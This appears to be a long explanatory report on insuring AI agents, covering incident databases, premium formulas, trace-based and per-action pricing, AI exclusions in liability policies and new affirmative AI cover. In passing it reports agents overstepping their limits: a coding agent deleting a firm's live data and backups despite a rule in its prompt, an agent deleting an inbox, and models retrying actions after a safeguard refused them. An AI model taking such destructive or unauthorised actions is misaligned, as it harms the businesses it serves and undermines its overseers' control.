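In aviation, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of mistakes and near misses, and airlines pool safety data through a programme called STEADES. Both protect the identity of those who report. Trout and colleagues consider these programmes highly effective, although flying also became safer for other reasons, such as better aircraft. They propose a similar voluntary database for AI at NIST, which does not regulate AI companies, just as NASA does not regulate airlines.

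Voluntary reports are better at revealing causes than at measuring rates. If reports of agents deleting data double, agents may have become more dangerous, or more people may have heard of the incident database. But 20 reports of the same confusing permission setting would justify fixing it, whatever the rate.

Pooling claims data helps insurers mainly by letting them learn faster. An insurer with 500 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim, can expect five claims a year. If agents change so much that claims data goes out of date after four months, the insurer would expect fewer than two claims before having to start again. Twenty such insurers together would expect about 33 in the same time, enough to notice a pattern.

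Insurers have nevertheless tended to keep data private when they think it gives them an advantage in pricing. In the United States, the obstacle to sharing is mostly competition rather than antitrust law, because a federal law exempts the pooling of claims data from antitrust rules. Trout and colleagues argue that data on AI will lose its value too quickly to be worth keeping private. Pooled data will age just as fast, however, and an insurer with a large share of the market would give its smaller rivals more than it got back. Insurers have still pooled data before, including anaesthesia claims and, after years of reluctance, data on cyberattacks.

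Companies that use or develop agents have more to fear from sharing, because a report could become evidence against them. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The state's Department of Justice subpoenaed the company in October, as OpenAI revealed more incidents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). After this case, a lawyer might well advise other companies to disclose as little as they can.

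Staying silent would not have hidden an attack on another company for long, since the victim could have reported it. Companies can hide near misses and internal losses much more easily, and these are also the incidents most likely to be missing from public databases. Insurers can make this worse. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

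Removing names helps, but a distinctive incident can still identify the company. People who followed the news in April 2026, for example, would recognise a deletion that took nine seconds at a firm serving car-rental companies. The database could publish only broad categories, such as "coding agent, excessive permissions, loss of $100,000 to $500,000", and let approved researchers see the rest. Some reviewers of the paper by Trout and colleagues also prefer general categories, because detailed forms for every industry would burden the companies filling them in.

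Trout and colleagues conclude that governments will have to require some reporting, because developers are unlikely to volunteer reports of near misses that could hurt their reputation. A legal duty to report would also keep honest companies from looking worse than competitors that stay silent. Current laws require reports only of the most serious incidents.

Insurers could fill some of the gap by requiring customers to report incidents and usage as a condition of cover. Without such a clause, an insurer whose policies have a $25,000 deductible may never hear about a $10,000 loss, or about a deletion that someone reversed in time. Customers will report such incidents honestly only if they trust the insurer not to raise their premium for every near miss.

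## How an insurer prices an AI agent

Past claims are a poor guide to what an AI agent will cost an insurer, because agents change so fast. Trout and colleagues estimate that an insurer's prices can take a year or more to reflect a claim, and by then the deployer may have changed the agent's model several times. Old claims overstate the risk if newer models make fewer mistakes, and understate it if the deployer has since let the agent make payments.

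Claims on agents are also scarce. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers relied on imagined scenarios and inventories of what each customer had at stake, and limited their own total exposure. Zhu thinks insurers of agents should start the same way, because policy terms and customers' expectations will be hard to change by the time a full claims history exists.

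Until insurers have enough claims data to price an AI agent, they can use three other kinds of evidence. Performance evaluations estimate how often the agent fails under the conditions expected in use. Insurers can adjust that estimate for the firm's precautions using ratings of its safeguards, and usage data show how much work the agent does. All three describe the agent the firm runs now, while past claims data average over many older agents.

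### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues combine this evidence in a simple formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − margin)

The figures below are illustrative. They are for a lender whose support agent handles 400,000 tasks a year.

| Term | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $8,000 average loss per failure | |
| Probability | 1 failure in 20,000 tasks | |
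| Exposure | 400,000 tasks a year | $160,000 |
| System (safeguards) | × 0.8 | $128,000 |
| Sector | × 1.3 | $166,400 |
| Accumulation (correlated losses) | × 1.25 | $208,000 |
| Margin | 35%, so ÷ 0.65 | $320,000 |

Insurers can estimate much of the **severity** of an agent's losses from past losses that didn't involve AI, since a data breach costs about the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, helps them estimate how large the worst losses could be. If skilled testers cannot get the agent to release more than one customer's record at a time, the insurer has less reason to fear a mass leak.

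The formula leaves out deductibles and limits, so its severity figure should be the average amount the insurer would pay under the policy. If every failure cost exactly $8,000, an insurer with a $25,000 deductible would never pay a claim. If one failure in 100 cost $800,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average cost would still be $8,000, but the insurer would pay $775,000 about once every five years.

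Until they have enough claims data, insurers estimate an agent's probability of failure from performance evaluations. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 20,000 tasks takes about 60,000 tests without a failure, so in practice the estimate will be partly a judgement.

Insurers commonly use a firm's revenue or size as a proxy for exposure, so a large bank with one agent that summarises documents could pay more than a small company whose agents answer every customer. Counting tasks or calls to the model avoids this problem.

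The **system** factor covers features that clearly affect risk but are hard to translate into a failure rate. Trout and colleagues want insurers to distinguish between strong and weak versions of the same safeguard. Against prompt injection, for example, the CaMeL design gives a firm guarantee by keeping the flow of instructions separate from outside data, while a filter only estimates which messages are hostile. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, so a factor of 0.8 is within existing practice.

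An insurer could easily count a safeguard twice. If the lender's agent had a confirmation step switched on during its tests, the failure rate of 1 in 20,000 already reflects that step, and a further 20% discount would make the policy too cheap. The insurer could also count regulatory costs twice. The sector factor is higher for finance because mistakes there can bring in regulators, but if the $8,000 average came from other lenders' losses, it already includes those costs.

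The **accumulation charge** is an extra charge for the chance that one cause will hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain term. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the failure of a model they all share, so a 25% charge can cover only part of that loss.

**Margin.** The insurer keeps 35% of the premium, or $112,000. Trout and colleagues call this profit, but it also has to pay for staff, brokers and capital, because no other part of the premium covers them. The lender's premium is twice the expected loss of $160,000. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates firms adopting AI, uses a heavier loading, with a general multiplier of 2.95. Neither figure comes from experience with real policies.

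### If the failure rate is wrong by a factor of ten

The premium is proportional to the failure rate, so any error in the rate carries straight through to the price:

| Failure rate | Failures a year | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 2 | $32,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20 | $320,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 200 | $3,200,000 |

Suppose the insurer thinks the middle rate has a 50% chance of being right and the other two have 25% each. The average premium is then $968,000, about three times the $320,000 premium at the middle rate, because the bad case raises the average far more than the good case lowers it. An insurer that charged $320,000 would lose money on average, but charging $968,000 would lead to adverse selection, because lenders with the best agents would not pay it.

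The insurer can learn a lot in the first month if it sees the failures of the lender's agent. The agent handles about 33,000 tasks a month, which would produce about 17 failures at the worst rate and one or two at the middle rate. After a month with no failures, the insurer's average premium would fall from $968,000 to about $121,000. After a month with two, it would fall to about $314,000. The insurer could therefore start with a short policy or a provisional price, then adjust the price.

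This works because the agent handles many tasks and fails often enough for the failures to be counted. A coding agent that accesses live systems only 500 times a year would probably have no failures in its first month at any of the three rates.

### Rating schedules

American property insurers have a well-established way to turn safeguards into prices. The Insurance Services Office, which has no connection with the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001, scores how well each community can put out fires. ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* lists the points in its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule:

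| Part | Points | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency communications | 10 | Emergency call handlers and their training (4) |
| Fire department | 50 | Firefighters available for a first alarm (15) |
| Water supply | 40 | Water available compared with what a fire would need (30) |
| Community risk reduction | 5.5 | Fire-code enforcement and public education (2.2 each) |

The total is 105.5. According to ISO's *Scores and PPC Ratings*, a community with 90 points or more is in Class 1, one with 80 to 89.99 is in Class 2, and so on, but a community must also meet minimum criteria for some classes. Verisk's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that virtually all American insurers of homes and business property use the classes in their premiums. States can adapt the schedule. Texas, for example, adds up to 4.26 points for training and technology, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's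 *What is the Public Protection Classification program?*

In an example from MTAS's *Importance of Insurance Ratings*, a homeowner who would pay $1 for fire insurance in Class 10 pays 93 cents in Class 9, 72 cents in Class 8 and 53 cents in Class 1. Moving from Class 9 to Class 8 saves 21 cents, more than the 19 cents saved by all seven steps from Class 8 to Class 1. In this example, most of the discount comes from reaching a decent level of protection, and further improvements save much less.

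The schedule also has a deduction called divergence. A superb fire department cannot do much without water, so ISO lowers the total if the scores for the fire department and the water supply are far apart. A schedule for agents would need something similar, because good test results are little comfort if one bad command can destroy everything. A simple version might look like this:

| Part | Points | What earns them |
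|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 35 | Narrow access, spending caps, and confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself |
| Test results | 30 | Low failure rates in recent performance evaluations and red teaming |
| Recovery | 20 | Separate backups, tested restoration and a way to undo actions |
| Monitoring | 15 | Complete traces, alerts and someone to respond to them |

Permissions get the most points here because they affect how often an agent causes losses and how large they are. Zhu similarly wants insurers to look beyond revenue and consider whether an agent can send payments, change live systems, make consequential decisions or control machinery.

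Suppose a firm scores 27 for tests and 13 for monitoring, but gives its agent a token like the one at PocketOS and keeps its backups in the same place as the live data. It gets 8 points for permissions and 4 for recovery, for a total of 52. That looks average, although the agent could delete the business's records with one command. A divergence rule could subtract half the gap between the percentage scores for tests (90%) and permissions (23%), which would reduce the total to about 18. The insurer could also set a minimum criterion and refuse to cover any agent that can delete both live data and backups with one token.

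The insurer would then convert the score into the system factor. If a score of 80 or more gave a factor of 0.8, 50 to 79 a factor of 1, and anything lower a factor of 1.5, the lender in the earlier example would pay $320,000, $400,000 or $600,000 respectively.

These points and factors are guesses. The fire schedule descends from one published in 1915, so its designers have had more than a century of fires to learn from. To support the approach, Trout and colleagues cite research in which up-to-date building codes saved $11 for every $1 they cost. That is good evidence for the codes, but an insurer cannot use it to decide how many points a particular safeguard deserves. Zhu recommends that insurers record AI-specific causes for every claim from the start, since otherwise the evidence needed to improve the weights will be lost in general categories such as "cyber". Until the weights improve,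 firms have a reason to pursue whichever points cost the least to earn.

### Pricing from traces

Two firms with the same safeguards can have very different risks, because one agent might edit test files while the other edits payroll. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* therefore prices each episode of work separately. An episode combines a customer, a task and a trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages and tool actions. The paper's simulated customers range from read-only users, with an average of $2,000 in exposed assets, to financial teams with $250,000.

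Good traces are not always available. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that after an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's inbox, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

With a usable trace, the method scores each action:

Action score = irreversibility × (w₁ × spread + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution)

Irreversibility runs from 0 for reading a file to 0.8 for sending an email and 1 for a permanent deletion. Spread reflects how many files, records or people the action could affect, scaled from 0 to 1. Uncertainty reflects how unsure the agent's choice was, timing is the action's position in the task, and attribution is how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent in the logs. The weights on these last four factors depend on the type of work, and for coding they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25 respectively.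 Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes a fault in how a program reads dates, then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check things, and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081. The migration, which the agent runs without a trial first, scores much higher:

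0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The score for the whole trace, R, mixes the average action with the worst ones, so that one dangerous step cannot hide among many safe ones:

R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

A standard S-shaped curve then converts R into a probability of failure:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) ≈ 22%

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

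That example leaves out the policy's terms, but the general formula for the insurer's expected payout includes them:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the limit and ρ the share of the loss the customer bears. The factor v reduces the payout if the evidence that the agent caused the loss is weak. Suppose a $20,000 loss has a 10% probability, the deductible is $1,750, the limit is $28,000, v is 0.8 and the customer bears 20%. The expected payout is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × ($20,000 − $1,750), or $1,168.

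The premium adds a charge for extreme losses:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, θ is an ordinary loading, and λ sets how much of the extreme loss the customer pays for. For the migration, θ is 5%, λ is 0.3, the extreme loss is about $18,327 and administration costs $50, so the premium is $12,324.

That is 42% of the amount at stake, for a single piece of work, so preventing the loss makes more sense than insuring it. The paper's rule is to intervene whenever the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of intervening, which the paper assumes is $80 for an engineer's review. In the example, the agent has to stop for review if the probability of failure exceeds 15% and the next action's irreversibility exceeds 0.5. The migration meets both conditions.

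However, the result is sensitive to small choices in the method. The example counts only the migration as the "worst" part of the trace, while the paper's general formula uses the worst fifth of the actions. In a trace of ten actions, that would also include the program edit. R would then fall to about 0.18, the final probability of failure to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The probability at the migration step would also stay just below 15%, so the agent would overwrite the live records without a review.

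### How many traces an insurer needs

The paper's main theorem concerns when pricing from traces beats charging one price for the whole product. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reduction in squared pricing error is at least

Δ − k × B² × F² × √((d log n + log(1/δ)) ÷ n)

Δ is the reduction that would be possible with unlimited data, n is the number of comparable past episodes, and d is the number of features the insurer takes from each trace. B is the largest possible loss, F is the limit on the size of the features, and k is a constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed is proportional to B⁴F⁴d/Δ². Doubling the number of features therefore about doubles the number of episodes needed, and halving the useful information in the traces (Δ) about quadruples it.

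This is why the paper recommends that insurers cover agents in a defined role, with fixed tasks and limited permissions. If the insurer records ten features for each action and a task has at most 20 actions, the task has at most 200 features. For a general-purpose agent, the number of features has no such limit. An insurer could still compress the agent's traces into a few numbers, but customers and claims adjusters would find it hard to check why the agent got a particular price.

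The theorem does not give insurers a specific number of episodes, because it leaves k unspecified. It also assumes that all episodes come from the same unchanging source. A new model breaks that assumption, so an insurer with 50,000 traces from the old model may have far fewer useful ones than it thinks. The paper therefore suggests that a major model upgrade should trigger a new assessment or a revised premium.

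### Simulated customers and real traces

In tests on 25,000 simulated episodes, charging everyone who uses the same product a single price produced an average pricing error of $17,700. Pricing from traces cut that error to $569. The single price overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. An insurer that asked customers what they use the agent for would avoid some of that error without traces.

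The simulation also made traces much more informative than real ones, because it generated their features from each episode's true probability of failure, with some random noise. Given one failed and one successful real coding run, the trace score alone would identify the failed one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A fuller version of the method would do so 64% of the time, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tools would do so 68% of the time. The $569 error is therefore a poor guide to the method's accuracy with real customers.

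The relationship can reverse in customer service, where an agent that takes few actions may be failing because its rules prevent it from helping. The insurer would therefore have to fit a separate curve for each type of work.

The paper used 1,000 real coding traces to compare ways of deciding when to intervene. One rule stopped the agent for review when the expected saving justified it. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069, and required intervention in 19% of episodes. A simpler rule, which intervened on every deletion, database command or financial action, required intervention in 26% of episodes and reduced that average only to $5,018. Changing the premium alone had no effect on these losses, because it only changes who pays for them.

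The traces in this test were real, but the researchers used fixed rules to assign each one a customer, a hypothetical dollar loss and a review cost. They also assumed how much of the loss a review would prevent. The 72% figure is reasonable evidence that targeted reviews beat a blanket rule under these assumptions, but it does not mean a real firm's worst losses would fall by 72%.

Experts reviewed pre-filled labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 unchanged, but seeing a label already filled in makes agreement more likely. They fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly in the rest. The audit supports the ranking of risks more than the dollar amounts, and the researchers do not present the results as final insurance rates.

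Better information did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, as in the migration example, premiums covered claims and administration in only 24% of simulated periods. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 80%, but the migration would then cost $25,153 to insure, or 86% of the amount at stake, and fewer customers would buy. Premiums from a formula modelled on *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes holding agents' fees in escrow and underwriting individual transactions, covered costs in less than 5% of periods at either value of λ. In its own simulation, *Quantifying Trust* found a similar trade-off between protecting users and keeping the underwriter solvent.

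### Charging by use and monitoring the agent

The lender's $320,000 premium works out at 80 cents a task. Suppose an insurer has two customers using the same agent, one for 50,000 tasks a year and the other for 750,000. Charging by the task, instead of charging each customer the average of $320,000, would reduce the first customer's premium to $40,000 and raise the second's to $600,000, making cover affordable for the firm that is just trying agents out.

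Trout and colleagues compare this with car insurers that use devices to record how customers drive. They suggest that model providers and cloud companies could supply the data, because they already see much of it. Besides usage, an insurer would want to know which model version the agent runs on, whether content filters are on, how often the agent takes high-impact actions, and whether human approvals happen when they should. The insurer could also see from these data if a support agent started giving financial advice halfway through the year, and reassess it before a claim arrives.

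Tasks are an awkward unit, though, because a firm could combine 500 orders into one "task" and pay 80 cents for all of them. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, instead puts a price on each action before the agent carries it out. The system sorts actions into seven classes:

- reading
- adding data
- changing data
- destroying data
- small payments
- large payments
- commitments to outsiders

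The contract sets aside a reserve, and each risky action uses up some of it. If too little is left to cover an action, the system substitutes a safer one, such as recording a proposed deletion or drafting a large payment for a person to approve.

Chen tested the idea on database work, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to allow half of the agents' risky activity varied 22-fold between these settings, which supports pricing by what an agent does. In a live test with three models, the system prevented losses from all of them when the reserve was small, but the models differed in how often they retried after a refusal. Two firms with the same task and contract might therefore need different reserves if they use different models.

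In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), Chen also proves that breaking an action into smaller steps does not reduce the total charge within one contract boundary. But the contract approves small payments in advance, at no charge, so the insurer would also need to limit their total. The system controls only the actions that pass through it. It would have recorded the PocketOS agent's deletion instead of carrying it out, but only if the agent had no other way to send the command to Railway.

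Prices can also change during a task. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes multiplying the starting premium by the ratio of the current failure probability to the initial one. In the migration example, the probability rises from 4.7% at the start to 22.6% at the migration, so the premium would rise almost fivefold. A customer might try to avoid the increase by stopping the agent just before a risky step and restarting it, so the paper suggests a clause that bases the bill on the risk at the time of the alert.

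Cyber insurance provides some evidence that monitoring customers reduces claims. Many cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and warn them about weaknesses. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (the share of premiums spent on claims) well below the market average, and that the gap between them and the worst-performing quarter widened during the ransomware surge of 2020. Better selection and monitoring could explain these results. But a ranking by loss ratio will always put lucky insurers near the top, and many scholars doubt that cyber insurers do much to improve security.

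Monitoring also depends on customers' consent. Firms fear that their data could be used against them, so Proeve, in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, proposes an independent body between firms and insurers, similar to a credit rating agency. An insurer could also ask for less data. Monthly counts of tasks, failures and high-impact actions would be enough to update the lender's premium, and the lender could supply them without sharing any customer's messages.

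## What insurers cover, what they exclude, and losses that hit many customers at once

Most business insurance uses wording that predates AI agents. Insurers can leave that wording alone, exclude AI, or add terms that cover it explicitly. Their choice can determine whether a firm is covered for a given accident.

### One fire under three policies

Suppose a company that rents out outdoor gas heaters uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions. A café owner asks whether a heater is safe under a canvas awning, and the agent wrongly answers that it is. The awning catches fire, the fire does $300,000 of damage to the café, and the owner sues the rental company.

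Most companies have commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business accidentally injures people or damages their property. If the rental company's policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer will probably have to pay the $300,000, just as it would if an employee had given the same advice. This is called silent coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that standard policies covered AI losses for years because nothing in their wording excluded them.

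If a policy doesn't mention AI, though, the insurer might still refuse a claim by arguing that the agent was giving professional advice, which many general liability policies exclude. In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. This is also a problem for the insurer, which never charged for the agent and may not know that it exists. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately.

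If the policy excludes generative AI, the insurer can refuse the claim. The rental company then has to pay the $300,000 itself, and probably its own legal costs, because a liability insurer normally has to defend only the lawsuits its policy might cover. Those legal costs can hurt a small firm even if the lawsuit fails.

Affirmative coverage names AI losses and states the terms for paying them. With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer would pay $275,000 for a $300,000 fire loss. With a $100,000 limit, it would pay $100,000, so affirmative coverage can pay less than a policy that doesn't mention AI.

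Many agent losses fall outside general liability insurance. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a scenario from the insurer Cowbell in which an accounts-payable agent misreads approvals, pays some invoices twice and pays for cancelled orders. One supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money. General liability insurance wouldn't pay, even without an AI exclusion, because the firm has lost its own money and nobody has suffered an injury or property damage. It wouldn't pay for PocketOS's weekend of repair work either, for the same reason. For losses like these, the wording of cyber, crime and professional policies matters more.

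### The exclusions in use since January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, whose fire schedule sets property discounts, also writes standard policy forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes:

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes | Effect on the fire claim |
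|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Insurer can refuse it |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | None |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | None on the general liability policy |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims, so CG 40 48 is the narrowest of the forms for the rental company. It would matter a lot to a business whose agent publishes false statements about a competitor.

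All three forms define generative AI as any machine-learning software that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses" (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). The definition lists text, images, audio, video and code only as examples of that output. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk, the office's parent company, drew on definitions from governments and from the association of American state insurance regulators.

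An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. Other systems are harder to place, such as Lyons's example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. That system doesn't write or draw anything, but an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response.

The words "arising out of" may cause even more disputes. CG 40 47 excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI without requiring AI to be the main cause (text reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Suppose a builder asks a chatbot for a safety checklist, a manager edits it, and a worker from another firm is hurt because the final version lacks a step. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguities against the insurer. As of July 2026, no leading case had shown how they would interpret these forms, according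 to Insurance Journal.

The wording also does not specify whose AI it means. If a criminal used an AI agent to break into a building's heating controls and the boiler then injured a visitor, the owner's insurer might invoke the exclusion even though the owner had never used AI.

Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It even excludes claims over a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Some insurers' definitions of AI are confusing. The Insurer (2025) found that Cincinnati Financial had put broader language in front of the OECD's already broad definition, then added a phrase at the end that seemed to limit it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual defined AI partly as anything that uses AI. One policy could therefore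 cover an accident that another excludes, regardless of how safe the firm's agent was.

It is clearer which insurers have asked for AI exclusions than how many customers now have them. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* lists AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley among those that asked American regulators to allow the exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

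Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, but this is not a count of policies. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as beginning to appear on policies. It could spread quickly, because Verisk's standard forms underpin about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to an estimate cited by PYMNTS.

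Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding a risk they cannot price. The Verisk executive argues that if underwriters could not exclude it, they might refuse to insure some businesses, which would leave the rental company without cover even for ordinary accidents. But competition may discourage insurers from using the exclusion, since a customer that uses AI throughout its business has good reason to choose an insurer without it.

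A blanket exclusion is a problem for safety because careful and careless firms lose the same cover. None of the three standard forms makes an exception for an agent that meets a standard. An uninsured firm still has a reason to prevent its own losses, but a certificate does not restore its cover unless the insurer agrees to leave the exclusion off.

### Policies that name AI

Several insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. Their policies differ most in the trigger, the event that has to happen before the insurer pays.

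| Cover | Trigger or scope | Limit | Standard required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' policy, February 2026 | Actions of voice agents that its customers deploy | Not in the announcement | AIUC-1 |
| Armilla | AI performing worse than expected, at its 2025 launch | Market range of $2 million to $50 million | Armilla's own assessment |
| Munich Re | AI missing a promised level of performance | Same market range | Munich Re's own assessment |
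| Cowbell Prime One, April 2026 | AI incidents, within a cyber policy | Up to $10 million | None announced |
| Cowbell AI Liability, November 2026 | An "AI Incident" | Not in the announcement | None announced; Cowbell's own ratings |
| Coalition's additions, December 2026 | Errors in AI output, some regulatory violations, and stolen AI usage | Depends on the customer's policy | None announced |

PYMNTS reports that premiums for separate AI policies run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. It lists Munich Re and Armilla among the companies selling them.

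Munich Re and Armilla first offered cover for AI systems that underperform. For example, a developer might promise that its fraud detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and Munich Re would fund the compensation if it caught fewer. Armilla's cover, launched at Lloyd's in April 2025, paid for lawsuits only if a system had fallen below its expected performance. If the heater company's agent was right 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it, and its accuracy later fell to 85%, the cover could pay. If the agent gave its disastrous answer while it was still 95% accurate, that answer would be one of the expected errors, and the cover might pay nothing towards the café's claim.

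This kind of trigger works well for test results, because the test defines what was promised, but poorly for rare disasters. An agent that deletes a database once in 50,000 tasks can score almost perfectly before and after the deletion.

Cowbell's trigger is much broader. In Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an "AI Incident" includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output. It also includes manipulation by an attacker, a gradual decline in performance, and discrimination. Cowbell may pay to investigate the incident, correct the output and replace money the agent sent to the wrong place. Its liability cover may include injury or property damage caused by relying on AI output, so the café fire could qualify.

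Even when a loss triggers the policy, the cover for transaction losses pays only for money the firm can't recover. If the accounts-payable agent wrongly sends out $180,000 and the firm gets $110,000 back, the cover applies to the remaining $70,000. Good records of an agent's permissions are useful before a loss, and they would also make it easier to prove afterwards that the agent exceeded its authority. PocketOS at least had a rule in its prompt.

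The policy, for small and medium-sized American businesses, starts on 1 January 2027. Cowbell will sell it on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning state regulators don't approve its wording and price in the usual way. That makes it easier to introduce new cover, but customers generally cannot turn to a state guarantee fund if the insurer fails. According to Rosanes, as of August no admitted product replaced the cover that the exclusions had removed.

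Cowbell also offers AI cover to larger firms through Prime One, a cyber policy for companies with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Cowbell debuts Prime One cyber insurance with AI and quantum risk cover*, 2026).

Coalition, another cyber insurer, objects to putting AI in a separate policy. Its policy additions, described in Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026), confirm that its existing policies cover, for example, a technology company sued by a customer over an AI product that got worse over time. They also add cover for regulatory penalties where the law allows it. Covering AI within the cyber policy avoids some disputes between an AI insurer and a cyber insurer over which should pay for an accident like PocketOS's.

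The announcements describe what these policies cover in much more detail than what they exclude, so a buyer comparing them needs the full policy wording, especially the terms on failures at a model provider.

Insurers have published little about whether the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 changed their prices or terms. Cyber insurance often covers a break-in whatever tools the attacker used, so more frequent attacks could raise premiums without any change in policy wording. Cowbell and Coalition both now name "LLMjacking", in which an attacker runs up charges on a company's AI account, but neither presented this as a response to that autumn's attacks. In November, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reported a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing, but the warning concerned weak human oversight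 of firms' own agents rather than attacks by criminals.

### Whether certification lowers the premium

No public evidence shows that certification lowers the premium for an AI agent. The ElevenLabs policy is the closest to a test case. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the company's agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and ElevenLabs says the certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer the cover. The article doesn't name the insurers or compare prices with and without the certificate.

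If the account is right, the certificate affected whether ElevenLabs could buy insurance at all. That can matter more than a discount, because a firm that needs insurance to get a contract might be willing to pay full price. But this is one case, and both ElevenLabs and AIUC benefit from publicity about the policy.

Better evidence would be an insurer's published discount for certified agents, or quotes for similar firms with and without a certificate. But certified firms might pay less because they were already safer or gave their agents less dangerous work. Claims data would be needed to check whether the certificate predicted losses after adjusting for those differences. Insurers that sell non-admitted policies usually don't have to publish their rates, so such evidence may stay private.

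Cowbell's approach shows how an insurer might price safeguards without an outside certificate. Cowbell rates a business on observability (how well it monitors its AI), autonomy (what the AI may do by itself) and governance. It says these ratings draw on continuous data, and Bacudo reports that firms using Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can connect their systems to supply that data.

Harbor, a start-up that announced itself in October 2026, combines measurement with insurance in a similar way. In Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor says it lists all of a company's agents, blocks decisions that break the company's rules, and measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. Its risk framework draws on NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, so a public framework helps shape an insurer's questions even though no certificate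 is involved.

### Why limits are low

A $50 million limit is large for most businesses, but it might not cover even one lawsuit like Wolf River Electric's. Trout and colleagues think large companies could have billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers work together on data, standards and catastrophe models. The companies would stack policies in a "tower", in which one insurer might cover the first $10 million of a loss, a second the next $10 million, and so on.

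Limits are low partly because insurers know little about how often agents fail, and a low limit reduces the loss from a bad estimate. An insurer that assumes a failure rate of 1% when the real rate is 10% will lose far less with a $1 million limit than with a $100 million one.

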